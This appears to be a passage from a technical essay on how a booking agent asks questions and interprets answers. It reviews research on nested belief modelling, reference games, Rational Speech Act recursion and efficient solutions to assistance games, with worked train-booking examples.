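Suppose half of all travellers always mind changing trains. The other half mind only when they have luggage, which is on 40 per cent of their journeys. While booking one journey, the agent asks, "Do you mind changing trains?" It will use the answer to book later journeys when the traveller has no luggage. On those journeys, a direct train costs 3 units more, and a traveller who minds changing loses 4 units by doing so. The traveller could take the question to be about their journeys in general or only about today's.

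| How the traveller takes the question | How the agent takes the answer | Expected loss per later journey |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't ask | | 2.0 |
| In general | In general | 1.5 |
| About today | About today | 2.0 |
| About today | In general | 2.1 |

If the agent and the traveller both think the question is general, the agent books direct trains for exactly the people who need them. If both think it is about today, a "yes" raises the probability that the traveller always minds to only 0.71, which isn't enough to justify the surcharge, so the question is useless. If the traveller is thinking of today's suitcase but the agent records a permanent preference, asking is worse than not asking. The agent then books direct trains for every later trip without luggage, even though some travellers don't need them, and it can't detect the mistake from the answer.

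An agent that doesn't know how the person took the question can include this uncertainty in its answer model:

P(a | q, θ) = Σ P(g | q) · P(a | g, θ)

Here P(g | q) is the probability that the person thinks the question serves purpose g, and P(a | g, θ) is the probability that they would then answer a, given θ. If the two readings above are equally likely, then after a "yes" there is a 0.83 probability that the traveller always minds. Accounting for both readings prevents the agent from being overconfident, but it can't recover the information that the ambiguous wording lost.

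### Making the purpose plain

It is usually easier to remove the ambiguity. The agent could ask, "For future trips when you have no luggage, would you mind changing trains?" In the example, this saves up to 0.6 units on every later journey, so the extra words are worthwhile even if the traveller makes only a handful of journeys. The agent should state its purpose when the person could reasonably imagine several purposes and would answer differently depending on the purpose. It doesn't need to explain why it is asking "Window or aisle?" in the middle of a booking.

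In the whiskey calls, merchants mentioned the price about equally often after both openings, which gives no sign that people volunteer less when they know the purpose. But with 50 merchants in each group, a difference of 15 percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed.

How the agent describes its purpose probably matters more. Suppose three in ten travellers have a meeting to get to. Of those, 80 per cent would mention it if they thought the agent was choosing a departure time, but 10 per cent would if they thought it was only comparing prices. If a traveller says "cheap" and doesn't mention a meeting, the probability that they have one is 8 per cent when they think the agent is choosing a time and 28 per cent when they think it is comparing prices. So "I'm choosing your train for Thursday. Cheap or fast?" is a better question than "I'm comparing fares. Cheap or fast?" The first question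 gives travellers a reason to mention a meeting, so the agent learns more when they don't.

An agent should also avoid relying on hints. People understood "dog?" as "poodle?" because they could see the list of permitted questions, but a traveller can't see which questions an agent considered or why it rejected them. Suppose a company doesn't let its agent ask about disabilities, so the agent asks the closest permitted question, "Do you have any preferences about stations?" The traveller is more likely to give a useful answer if the agent adds that it can choose stations with step-free access.

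### Using what people volunteer

Because people answer the purpose as they understand it, their replies often contain more than the agent asked for. A shop that answers the whiskey question with "$5.59" gives the exact price, while "yes" would only rule out the lower prices. An agent that accepts only one of its prepared answers loses this extra information. If a traveller replies to "Shall I book the 9.15?" with "No, I have a meeting at noon, but the 8.45 would do," the agent learns about a deadline, an acceptable alternative and probably how much time the traveller needs between arriving and the meeting.

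The agent still has to interpret the alternative in light of the question. When someone offers bubble wrap instead of a blanket to a friend packing a mirror, they mean that it suits that task, not that it's the best substitute in general. Similarly, the traveller who suggests the 8.45 has said only that it suits this meeting, and may not like early trains. The agent should store the reason with the preference, so that it doesn't book the 8.45 for a weekend away.

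Volunteered information can also show that the question was based on a mistaken assumption. The restaurateurs who said they were closed were correcting the caller's plan, and an answer about credit cards would not have helped her. When a traveller replies to "Window or aisle?" with "Isn't this the sleeper?", the agent should first find out which train they think they are taking. If it just repeats the question, the traveller may choose a seat on a train they didn't mean to take.

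The same reasoning lets an agent learn from the questions that people ask it. In the train example, the agent assigns a probability of 0.2 that the traveller wants the fast fare. Suppose the traveller asks, "Does anything get in before noon?" If 60 per cent of travellers who want the fast fare would ask this, and 10 per cent of those who want the cheap one would, the probability rises to 0.6. The agent has learned something about θ without interrupting the traveller, and its reply can include the price of the fast train as well as the arrival time.

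## Choosing how deeply agent and person should model each other

When an agent asks "Window or aisle?" and a traveller concludes that it has settled the fare, the traveller is using a model of the agent's model of them. The agent can anticipate that conclusion, the traveller can anticipate that it will, and so on indefinitely. Keurulainen, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *The Role of Higher-Order Cognitive Models in Active Learning*, describe six levels at which the two could stop. The person is at the odd levels and the agent at the even ones, and above level 1 each models the other at the level below.

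| Level | Who | What they model | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Nothing about the agent | "Cheap, please." |
| 2 | Agent | How a literal person answers | "Window or aisle?" |
| 3 | Person | What the agent believes about them | "Window. But I need the fast train." |
| 4 | Agent | What the person will infer from its question | "A cheap train with a window seat, or a cheap one with an aisle seat?" |
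| 5 | Person | Why the agent asked | "So you've settled on cheap. That's right, and I'd like the window." |
| 6 | Agent | How the person will work out why it asked | "You do need to be there by noon, don't you?" |

At level 1, the person answers according to P(a | q, θ), whatever the agent believes. At level 2, the agent holds a belief b_A about θ, treats every answer as literal and tends to ask whatever it expects to be most useful:

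P(q | b_A) ∝ exp(β_A · E[U(a)])

U(a) is the usefulness of answer a, E is the average over the answers the agent expects, and β_A controls how reliably the agent picks the best question. U can be, for example, information gain or volume removal. A level 2 agent treats a question only as a way of getting an answer.

At level 3, the person has a belief about the agent's belief and updates it when they hear a question:

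P(b_A | q) ∝ P(q | b_A) · P(b_A)

They can then see what the agent has misunderstood and choose an answer that puts it right:

P(a | q, θ) ∝ exp(β_P · E[P(θ | q, a, b_A)])

A level 3 person favours answers that would lead the agent to give the person's true preferences a high probability, averaged over what the agent might believe now. Milli and Dragan's pedagogic person does much the same, but knows the agent's starting belief, which a level 3 person has to infer from the agent's questions.

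At level 4, the agent takes this reasoning into account. It can interpret an answer as one the person chose to teach it, and it can choose a question for what the person will learn from hearing it. The question's value as a message is P(b_A | q), the probability the person assigns to the agent's real belief after hearing the question. Keurulainen and colleagues suggest weighing this value against the usefulness of the answer, as Habibian and colleagues do with their revealing questions. An agent could also ask a question to show that a feature matters, for example by asking about changes when the cheap route has three.

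### Questions that aren't requests

A level 5 person knows that the agent may ask a question either to get information or to give it, and works out which. The test is a *Bayes factor*, which compares how well two explanations predict the same event:

BF = [Σ P₂(q | b_A) · P(b_A)] / [Σ P₄(q | b_A) · P(b_A)]

P₂ is the probability that an agent asking only to learn would choose this question, and P₄ is the probability that an agent asking only to show what it believes would choose it. The person doesn't know what the agent believes, so each sum runs over every belief it might have. A value above 1 is evidence that the question is a real request, which the paper calls *literal*. A value below 1 is evidence that it is *rhetorical*, meaning the agent asked it to convey something.

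Suppose the traveller mentioned a noon meeting earlier, and the agent asks, "You do need to be there by noon, don't you?" If the agent remembers the meeting, it would ask this to learn something with probability 0.01 and to show what it knows with probability 0.3. If it has lost track of the meeting, those probabilities are 0.6 and 0.

| Traveller's probability that the agent has lost track | Bayes factor | What the evidence favours |
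|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | Rhetorical question |
| 0.05 | 0.14 | Rhetorical question |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | Real request |

The same words reassure a traveller who trusts the agent's memory and worry one who doesn't. Their effect also depends on what the traveller expects of the agent's questions in general. If the traveller thinks nine in ten are real requests, a Bayes factor of 0.14 still leaves odds of about 5 to 4 that this one is.

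Keurulainen and colleagues argue that a question with an obvious answer will probably have a Bayes factor far below 1, because an agent that wants information has almost no reason to ask it. But the Bayes factor also depends on whether an agent with something to convey would ask it. An agent would learn nothing by asking "Is London in England?", but the person would also learn nothing about the agent's beliefs from the question, so its Bayes factor could be close to 1.

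A level 6 agent chooses its question so that the person will recognise it as rhetorical. Suppose it wants to show that it remembers the meeting. It could ask, "You do need to be there by noon, don't you?" The answer is so obvious that the traveller will look for another reason for the question. "Would arriving at 11.15 give you enough time?" would work less well, because the agent may not know how far the office is from the station, so the traveller might take it as a real request. A level 2 agent would rank the noon question last. The paper describes level 6 in a single sentence, with no formula or simulation.

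### A simulated car buyer

The paper simulates a level 3 person visiting a website that sells cars. The site tries to estimate the visitor's preferred price. Its belief about that price has two peaks, because some customers want cheap used cars and others want luxury ones. It shows two cars at a time and favours pairs with a high expected information gain. The visitor uses these pairs to estimate the site's belief, by looking for the one that would make the pairs most informative in total.

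In one run, the site was 90 per cent sure which group the visitor belonged to. After seeing five pairs, the visitor had inferred a belief that predicted much the same informative questions as the site's real belief. In another run, the site was only 60 per cent sure, and the visitor saw 20 pairs. The visitor couldn't recover the site's belief exactly but could tell where its peaks were and that the site was unsure about the group.

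In the last run, the visitor's preferred price was in the group that the site had rated unlikely, and the visitor could now teach the site by making up a comparison and answering it. A visitor who ignored the site's questions compared two prices close to the one they wanted, while one who had inferred the site's mistake from five pairs compared the price they wanted with the price the site predicted. Similarly, a traveller corrects an agent more effectively by saying "I'd take the fast train over the cheap one" than by choosing between two fast trains.

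These are single illustrations. The paper doesn't measure how much faster the site would learn, and it had no human participants. The visitor's method also ignores the other questions the site could have asked. Suppose a traveller hears "Window or aisle?" and wonders whether the agent is unsure only about the seat or equally unsure about the fare. The answer is worth 1 bit either way, so the visitor's method can't distinguish the two possibilities. But an agent that was unsure about both might well have asked about the fare. With β_A = 3 per bit, a calculation that includes this alternative question raises the probability that only the seat is undecided from 0.50 to 0.66.

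### Seven predictions to check

Keurulainen and colleagues end by asking which approximations would preserve the kinds of behaviour that deeper models predict. Their definitions and simulations imply seven predictions, which a designer can use as a checklist:

1. The agent's next question changes with its belief, and it doesn't ask about things it already knows (level 2).
2. The person's idea of what the agent believes changes when they hear a question, before they have answered it (level 3).
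3. When the questions reveal a false belief, the person contrasts that belief with the truth and doesn't just describe what they like (level 3).
4. The agent sometimes gives up information in order to ask a question that shows what it believes (level 4).
5. The agent draws different conclusions from the same answer, depending on what its question had shown the person. For example, silence about the fare is stronger evidence for "cheap" if the agent offered only cheap trains (level 4).
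6. The person takes the same words as a request if the agent might not know the answer, and as a remark if it surely does (level 5).
7. An agent with something to convey prefers a question whose answer is obvious (level 6).

### How many steps people take

Psychologists study depth of reasoning with *reference games*. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* (Mayn and Demberg, 2026) uses a version in which a listener sees three coloured shapes and a message from a sender, who can only say "red", "green", "triangle" or "circle". In a simple puzzle, the shapes are a red square, a red triangle and a blue circle, and the message is "red". A sender who meant the triangle could have said "triangle", so they probably mean the square. In a complex puzzle, a red circle replaces the red square. The sender could still have said "triangle" to identify the triangle, but "circle"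 would have fitted two shapes, so "red" probably means the red circle.

A literal listener can only guess in both puzzles. One step of reasoning solves the simple puzzle, because a sender who picks true words at random always says "red" for the square but only half the time for the triangle. The complex puzzle takes two steps, because the listener has to imagine a sender who considers how a literal listener would understand each word. A level 3 person also needs two steps, to model an agent that models a literal person. A level 5 person needs four steps.

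*Optimal Reasoning About Referential Expressions* (Degen and Franke) and *Reasoning in Reference Games* (Franke and Degen, 2016) reported earlier versions with pictures of monsters and robots. They also tested people as senders.

| Study | Role | People recruited | Simple puzzles correct | Complex puzzles correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degen and Franke | Listener | 30 | 79% | 54% |
| Degen and Franke | Sender | 30 | 95% | 50% |
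| Franke and Degen (2016) | Listener | 60 | 77% | 57% |
| Franke and Degen (2016) | Sender | 60 | 82% | 53% |
| Mayn and Demberg | Listener | 300 | 72% | 62% |

Guessing would give about 50 per cent, so people usually manage one step and often fail at two. But these averages hide large differences between individuals. Franke and Degen estimated how many people of each kind there were from each person's pattern of choices, and Mayn and Demberg grouped their 254 remaining participants by their scores:

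| | No steps | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franke and Degen (2016), listeners | 30% | 56% | 14% |
| Franke and Degen (2016), senders | 12% | 84% | 4% |
| Mayn and Demberg, listeners | 34% | 26% | 40% |

A designer who looked only at averages could easily miss this. In Franke and Degen's data, a model in which all senders take one step of reasoning and all listeners take two matched the average choices almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.997, but it fit individual listeners very poorly. Even when the model let 5 per cent of listeners take fewer steps, the data favoured the mixed model by a factor of about 36 billion. The senders were more alike, and the data slightly favoured the assumption that 95 per cent of them take one step.

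*High Performance on a Pragmatic Task* argues that a correct choice also doesn't prove that someone reasoned their way to it. Mayn and Demberg therefore asked people to explain their choices. Of the 89 people in the two-step group whose explanations fitted one of the expected patterns, 70 described correct reasoning for both puzzles, while 17 said they had guessed on the complex one. In the one-step group, only 21 of 48 gave the expected pair of explanations. The one-step model assumes a sender who picks words at random, but nobody solved the simple puzzle by imagining such a sender. They thought about what the sender would have said to mean something else. The levels are therefore a better description of which puzzles people can solve than of how they solve them.

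People who scored higher on tests of logical reasoning and of understanding other people's mental states drew more of these inferences, but the researchers found no evidence that working memory mattered. *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks* concludes from such studies that people who play these games without preparation show no particularly robust tendency towards two-step reasoning.

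### Depth depends on the partner

The number of steps a person takes depends partly on who they think they are dealing with. Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2025), in *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, told people that an ambiguous message came either from an adult or from a four-year-old. People were much more likely to look for an implied meaning, rather than take the message literally, when they thought it came from an adult. Mayn (2026), in *The Dynamics of Pragmatics*, suggests that people are less willing to make this effort when a speaker doesn't seem competent or cooperative enough. She also found that they adjust quickly to a particular speaker during an interaction.

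Mayn and Demberg report that in an earlier study, people who received messages from a simple computer program, and knew how it worked, took the messages literally, without making even the single step of inference that most people manage with a human sender. A traveller who thinks of a booking agent as a form with a chat window may therefore read nothing into its questions, however carefully it chose them. The same traveller might read a great deal into them after the agent has made a few perceptive remarks.

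### Speakers and listeners at different levels

Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024), in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, simulated what happens when two partners reason to different depths. A speaker had to identify one of five pictures by naming its colour, its shape or both, with a penalty for each word. One speaker expected a literal listener. The other expected a listener who would consider what it could have said instead, so it left more unsaid. The listener was a neural network that had learned the words imperfectly. The table shows how often it chose the right picture:

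| | Speaker expects a literal listener | Speaker expects a reasoning listener |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener | 85.5% | 80.5% |
| Reasoning listener | 85.6% | 81.2% |

Both listeners did significantly better with the speaker who assumed less, although the researchers had expected matched levels to work best. In games of this size, that speaker averaged 1.24 words per message, compared with 1.09 for the other speaker, and the extra words made up for gaps in the listener's vocabulary. Reasoning helped the listener significantly only with the terser speaker, and then by less than one percentage point.

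Naszádi and colleagues also had listeners learn the words from each speaker, then tested them with the more explicit one. Literal learners scored 80.7 per cent after learning from the explicit speaker and 79.1 per cent after learning from the terse one. Listeners who reasoned about the speaker while learning scored 84.8 and 83.2 per cent. Reasoning helped much more during learning than when the researchers added it afterwards, which is relevant to an agent that is learning what a person's answers mean.

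These results suggest that an agent should listen for implied meanings but speak plainly. The advice about listening is riskier, because the simulation did not include a speaker who chose true words at random. A listener who reasons about implied meanings would misunderstand such a speaker, as in Milli and Dragan's ranking. The simulated world also had only six colours and five shapes.

The human data also support plain speech. In Mayn and Demberg's game, people understood 99 per cent of unambiguous messages and 62 per cent of complex ones. Suppose an agent used a hint as difficult as those complex messages to tell a traveller which fare it was about to book, and each misunderstanding led to a loss of 10 units. The hint would lose 3.7 units more on average than a plain statement, so it would be worth using only if the reading it saved the traveller were worth more than that.

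### The case for and against another level

The best argument for deeper models is that people draw conclusions from an agent's questions even if its designer didn't plan for it. An agent that ignores this can mislead a traveller about the fare and then misinterpret their silence. Keurulainen and colleagues expect deeper models to let an agent ask fewer questions and to make the agent easier to understand. They also point out that a level 2 agent can already benefit from a level 3 person who corrects its mistakes. So level 4 adds only the benefit of an agent that expects and invites such corrections.

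But every level adds an assumption about the partner that may be false. The reference games test at most two steps, and many people fail at the second, so the games don't support assuming the four steps of a level 5 person. When people understand rhetorical questions in ordinary conversation, they may be recognising a familiar phrase or tone of voice without calculating anything like a Bayes factor. An agent that can write sentences also rarely needs a rhetorical question. "I've noted your noon meeting" is just as short as the question and doesn't leave the traveller wondering whether the agent has lost track.

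A deeper model can also be less detailed. Parekh, Bramblett and colleagues (2024) argue in *Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate How Humans Predict a Robot will Behave* that people sort a robot's behaviour into broad patterns, such as "merging" or "staying in lane". They showed 22 people short clips of two cars or two moving figures and asked them to predict what one of the two would do next. A model restricted to a small set of patterns matched people's predictions significantly better than one that could represent behaviour in finer gradations. The study compared only two neural networks, so the restricted one may have done better for technical reasons. A further test used recorded traffic, which shows what cars did but not what people expected. Still, an agent may need to know only whether the traveller thinks the fare is settled, rather than the exact probability the traveller gives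 to every belief the agent might have.

### What to observe before adding a level

Before making an agent more sophisticated, a designer can check whether people behave in the way that the next level assumes.

| Before building | Look for this in people |
|---|---|
| A level 4 agent | Their answers or unprompted remarks depend on what the question suggests the agent believes |
| An agent that expects level 5 people | They react differently to the same question when the agent must already know the answer |
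| A level 6 agent | They understand an obvious question better than a plain statement |

To test for level 3 behaviour, a designer could ask participants to book a fast train through the agent. The agent would ask half of them "Window or aisle?" and the other half "Window or aisle on the cheap train?" If more people in the second group mention the fast train before the agent books, they have noticed that it wrongly believes they want the cheap one and tried to correct it. Keurulainen and colleagues suggest using corrections like this as evidence. The designer would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 40 per cent in the share who mention the fast train.

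To justify building the extra level, the deeper agent should both show a clear difference and make better bookings for people whose preferences the designer knows. The fairest comparison is with a level 2 agent that says what it believes before each question. If that agent does equally well, the designer doesn't need the extra level.

If people differ as much as the reference games suggest, the agent can estimate how deeply each person models it. Suppose it starts by assuming that 40 per cent of travellers infer its beliefs from its questions, the share of two-step listeners in Mayn and Demberg's study. If 70 per cent of those travellers would correct a false belief, compared with 10 per cent of the others, one correction raises the probability that a traveller is making these inferences from 0.4 to 0.82. If the agent reveals a false belief and the traveller doesn't correct it, the probability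 falls to 0.18. The agent should speak plainly in both cases, but after a correction it has more reason to treat the traveller's silence about the fare as agreement.

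## Approximating optimal communication

Each level in the previous section is a point at which to stop a calculation that could continue indefinitely. A designer could avoid choosing a level by computing optimal communication, the best pair of strategies for asking and answering. This is possible only for very small problems, so an agent that considers what the person thinks of it has to approximate.

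### Why the exact solution is out of reach

The first obstacle is the number of possible nested beliefs. In the train example, θ has four possible values. If we record probabilities only in steps of 10 percentage points, the agent could hold 286 different beliefs about θ. The person's belief about the agent's belief divides probability among those 286, and at the same precision it can take about 10^18 values. The agent's belief about the person's belief can take about 10^174 values. As *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* notes, this hierarchy of beliefs is in principle infinite.

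Searching for good strategies without writing the beliefs down is also hard. The problem is a decentralised POMDP, in which partners share a goal but see different things. The general problem is NEXP-complete, so provably no method can solve every case efficiently. General methods take doubly exponential time, so making the problem slightly larger can square the running time, from a thousand steps to a million, and then to a trillion.

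### Turning the game into a POMDP

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an assistance game is easier than this because the only private information is θ, which the person learns at the start. Both players see everything that happens afterwards.

The proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see and instructs them before each turn. The coordinator gives the agent an action and the person a rule, such as "say 'fast' if you want the fast fare, and otherwise name your seat." The coordinator doesn't know θ, but can update a belief about it from what the person says. This turns the two-player game into a one-player POMDP. Each hidden state combines a situation with a value of θ, so |S| situations and |Θ| possible values of θ give |S| · |Θ| hidden states.

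The nested beliefs also disappear. The person knows the rule and has seen the same events as the agent, so they can work out exactly what the agent believes. The agent knows this, and neither has anything more to infer about the other's beliefs.

This works only if the two coordinate perfectly before the person learns θ, and if the person knows what the agent believed at the start. These assumptions remove much of what makes questions interesting, because the traveller can't learn what the agent believes from a question if they already know it. A real booking agent may have records of past journeys that the traveller has forgotten. To include these records in the game, the coordinator would also need a rule for the agent that covers everything the records might contain, and some of the saving would be lost.

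The reduced problem also has many actions. If the traveller can say "cheap", "fast", "window" or "aisle", a rule assigns one of those words to each of the four values of θ, so there are 4^4 = 256 rules. In general, the coordinator chooses among |A_P|^|Θ| · |A_A| instructions, where |A_P| and |A_A| are the numbers of actions available to the person and the agent. With ten yes-or-no preferences instead of two, there would be about 10^616 rules.

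### A cheaper update

The coordinator doesn't have to try every rule. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the fact that the person knows θ. Once the agent has a plan, the best reply for each θ can be found separately, which takes 4 × 4 = 16 comparisons in the train example instead of 256 rules. Their method works backwards from the last turn:

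1. Take a plan σ for the agent. It consists of an action now, a_A, and a follow-up plan v(a_P) for each thing the person might do.
2. For each state s, which includes θ, work out how well each of the person's actions would turn out under that plan.
3. Assume that the person takes the best action, and record the value of the plan.
4. Discard plans that are never the best, then move one turn earlier.

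Steps 2 and 3 amount to

V_σ(s) = R(s) + γ · max Σ P(s′ | s, a_P, a_A) · V_v(a_P)(s′)

where the maximum is over the person's actions a_P and the sum is over the next states s′. The number of actions in the POMDP falls from |A_P|^|Θ| · |A_A| to |A_A|, and Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting strategy is still optimal.

They tested the method on a cooking game in which the agent doesn't know which recipe the person wants. With two ingredients, the times to solve it exactly were:

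| Possible recipes | Standard method | New update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

Adding ingredients made the game harder to solve than adding recipes did, because the agent's plan must include a response to each action the person might take. With three ingredients, the standard method failed to finish within two hours, while the new update took five seconds. In a larger game with four recipes and four ingredients, a solver that samples possible futures scored 0.63 out of 1 after 30,000 samples with the update, compared with 0.43 without it.

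In step 3, the designer can replace the best action with the noisy choice model. The update then allows for mistakes, but it still assumes that the person knows the agent's plan and takes it into account when choosing.

The solutions include teaching that nobody programmed. In one game, the person wants either soup or a sandwich. If they want soup, they add tomatoes, which a sandwich doesn't need. If they want a sandwich, they do nothing for a turn, because both recipes contain bread and adding it could confuse the agent. If they were cooking alone, waiting would waste time.

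Malik and colleagues also tried simulated people who didn't teach. The pair made the right dish more than 90 per cent of the time when the person taught, even with some noise in their choices. When the person acted as if alone, the figure was about 70 per cent without noise and 40 per cent with it. A very preliminary pilot study found some signs that real people teach this way.

### The pragmatic-pedagogic algorithm

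*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* had already tackled the same problem with a noisy person. If b_A is the agent's belief, the person chooses an action with probability

P(a_P | b_A, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(b_A, a_P; θ))

where Q is the result the pair can expect if the person takes that action. The agent then updates its belief on the assumption that the person chose in this way:

b′_A(θ) ∝ P(a_P | b_A, θ) · b_A(θ)

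(The full version also includes the current situation and the agent's own action.) The definitions are circular, because Q depends on what the agent will believe afterwards, which depends on how people choose, which depends on Q. The algorithm looks for a *fixed point*, a set of values that satisfies all the equations at once. It starts with the last turn and works backwards.

In the earlier quiet-coach example, half of travellers need quiet and always choose the quiet train. Let x be the probability that someone who doesn't mind also chooses that train. Each further round of mutual reasoning changes x to x / (1 + 2x), so x falls from its literal value of 1/2 to 1/4, then 1/6, then 1/8. The agent's belief that someone who chose the quiet train needs quiet rises from 0.67 to 0.80, 0.86 and 0.89. Instead of continuing these rounds for ever, we can find the fixed point by solving x = x / (1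 + 2x), which gives x = 0. This means that only people who need quiet choose the quiet train.

The paper's test was another cooking game, with four recipes. The table shows how often the pair made the right dish:

| How reliably the person picks the best action | Literal agent, person acts as if alone | Pragmatic agent, person teaches |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
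| Always | 71% | 100% |

In an example with two recipes, the person wants soup, but the agent believes they want salad. On the second turn, the person waits instead of adding spinach. A literal agent misses the hint, while a pragmatic one reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach. The person acts the same way with either agent, so the whole benefit comes from how the agent interprets those actions.

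These results show what two partners can achieve when each has the right model of the other. The simulated people knew the agent's belief, and the agent knew how they would choose. There may be more than one fixed point. Suppose a person can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Pressing blue to ask for red works as well as pressing blue to ask for blue, if both partners expect it. The paper suggests that people settle on whichever convention stands out, but the equations don't capture this. The problem is also still a kind of POMDP, so it is intractable in general.

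### Stopping early, worked by hand

The simplest approximation is to stop after a few steps of reasoning. A small game shows what each step adds. Three trains are available, and the traveller can say only one word to show which they want.

- Train A has a café.
- Train B has a café and a quiet coach.
- Train C has a quiet coach and Wi-Fi.

At depth 0 the agent takes words literally. "Café" fits A and B equally well, "quiet" fits B and C, and "Wi-Fi" fits only C.

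At depth 1 the agent imagines a traveller who picks a true word at random. Someone who wants A always says "café", and someone who wants B says it half the time, so after "café" the probability of A is 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67. After "quiet", B and C are equally likely, because people who want either one say it half the time.

At depth 2 the agent imagines a traveller who chooses each word in proportion to the chance that a literal agent would correctly infer from it what they want. For someone who wants C, that chance is 1 with "Wi-Fi" and 0.5 with "quiet", so they say "quiet" only a third of the time. Someone who wants B has no better word than "quiet" and says it half the time. After hearing "quiet", the agent gives B a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.33) = 0.60.

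| Depth | After "café", probability of A | After "quiet", probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The agent draws the inference from "café" at depth 1 and the inference from "quiet" at depth 2, so it must reach depth 2 to make both. Further depth makes it more confident but never changes its choice of train.

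### Why deeper reasoning can do worse

Researchers had widely assumed that each further round of reasoning in a Rational Speech Act model makes communication more successful. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, prove that this is false. They show that the rounds increase a different quantity:

G = H(words | meaning) + α · U

U is the expected utility of communicating, which rises with the probability the listener gives to the intended meaning and falls with the effort the words take. H(words | meaning) measures how unpredictably the speaker chooses words for a given meaning. The parameter α has much the same effect as β. At α = 1, a speaker chooses words in proportion to the chance of being understood.

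The listener can't change how unpredictable the speaker is, so the listener's step can only improve U. The speaker's step improves the total, G, but it may do so by making the speaker's words more varied while lowering U. If the speaker's step lowers U by more than the listener's next step raises it, communication gets worse with depth.

Two trains and two words are enough to see this. Suppose each word fits its own train nine times better than the other train, so a literal listener gives the right train odds of 9 to 1. With no cost for words, each round raises those odds to the power α:

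| | Literal | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 | 9 | 3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| α = 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| α = 2 | 9 | 81 | 6,561 | 43 million |

When α is below 1, each side allows for the other's noise and then adds its own, until the words mean almost nothing. Zaslavsky and colleagues prove that α = 1 is the turning point whenever the meanings are equally likely, there are as many words as meanings, using a word takes no effort, and every word fits every meaning at least slightly. If some words are false of some meanings, as in the game with three trains, the words can't lose all their meaning. Even then, their simulations with α below 1 ended with lower utility than those with α at 1 or above.

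Deeper models can also be worse at predicting people. The researchers compared their models with people's choices in a game that has the same structure as the three trains, but uses faces with glasses, hats and moustaches. The predictions improved over the first few rounds and then got worse. The standard model fitted best after one round of speaker and listener (depth 2 in the table of three trains), with a correlation of 0.98. A variant in which speakers favour words they already use often fitted best after five rounds (correlation 0.97). So a good fit at some depth is weak evidence that people take that many steps.

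### Communication as optimal transport

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, go straight to the limit of the recursion. They use *optimal transport*, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least effort, which began as a problem about moving piles of earth. Here the "earth" is probability, and the task is to match the things a person might want with the things they might say. Matching preferences θ with a word d has the cost

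C(θ, d) = −log P(θ | d) + s(d)

where P(θ | d) is the probability that the listener infers θ from the word, and s(d) is the effort of saying it. A second term, weighted by 1/λ, rewards plans that spread probability more widely. The best plan comes from a simple procedure:

1. Make a table with a row for each word and a column for each θ, showing how well they fit.
2. Raise every entry to the power λ.
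3. Rescale each column so that its sum matches how likely that θ is.
4. Rescale each row so that its sum matches how likely that word is.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the table stops changing.

With λ = 1 and everything equally likely, rescaling the columns gives the speaker and rescaling the rows gives the listener, so the three-train calculation was this procedure stopped early. If the rescaling continues, each word ends up naming one train. The designer no longer has to represent beliefs about beliefs, and if the assumptions change slightly, the agent can adjust the finished table instead of starting again. In simulations, adjusting the table worked very well when the fit between words and meanings changed, but only modestly well when the words' probabilities changed.

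Stopping early can lose a lot of accuracy. In one of the paper's simulations, a speaker says how many of three apples are red, and the literal meaning of "two" is "at least two". After one step of reasoning by each side, the listener recovers the right number half the time. At the limit, "two" means exactly two and the listener is always right. In other simulations, one partner had a slightly wrong table of how the words fit. Plans taken to the limit held up better than one-step plans, and their advantage grew with the size of the table. But a large λ made communication fragile, because it exaggerates small differences between the partners' tables. In the extreme, the partners can settle on completely different codes.

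Both partners in these simulations followed the same procedure to the end, so this result does not contradict the finding that deeper models predict people less well. In Mayn and Demberg's reference game, only 40 per cent of people could manage two steps of reasoning. An agent that reasons to the limit with such people will be far too sure of what they mean.

### Reasoning about one example at a time

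An agent can also learn from examples. In program synthesis, a person gives a computer a few examples of what a program should do, and the computer has to find the program. *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020) applies the Rational Speech Act model to this task. It assumes that people choose examples one at a time, taking the earlier ones into account, so that the computer doesn't have to compare every possible set of examples.

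They illustrate this with a row of four cells, some of which form an unbroken line. Suppose the person says that the second cell is filled and then that the third is. Four lines fit, and a literal agent gives each a probability of 0.25. A pragmatic agent considers what else the person could have pointed out:

| Filled cells | Literal | Pragmatic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
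| 2 to 4 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 1 to 4 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

Someone who wanted the longest line would probably have mentioned an end cell. The shortcut has a drawback: the order in which the person mentions the cells affects the result, though few people would expect it to. If the person mentions the third cell first, cells 2 and 3 are still the most likely, but the second and third places in the table swap.

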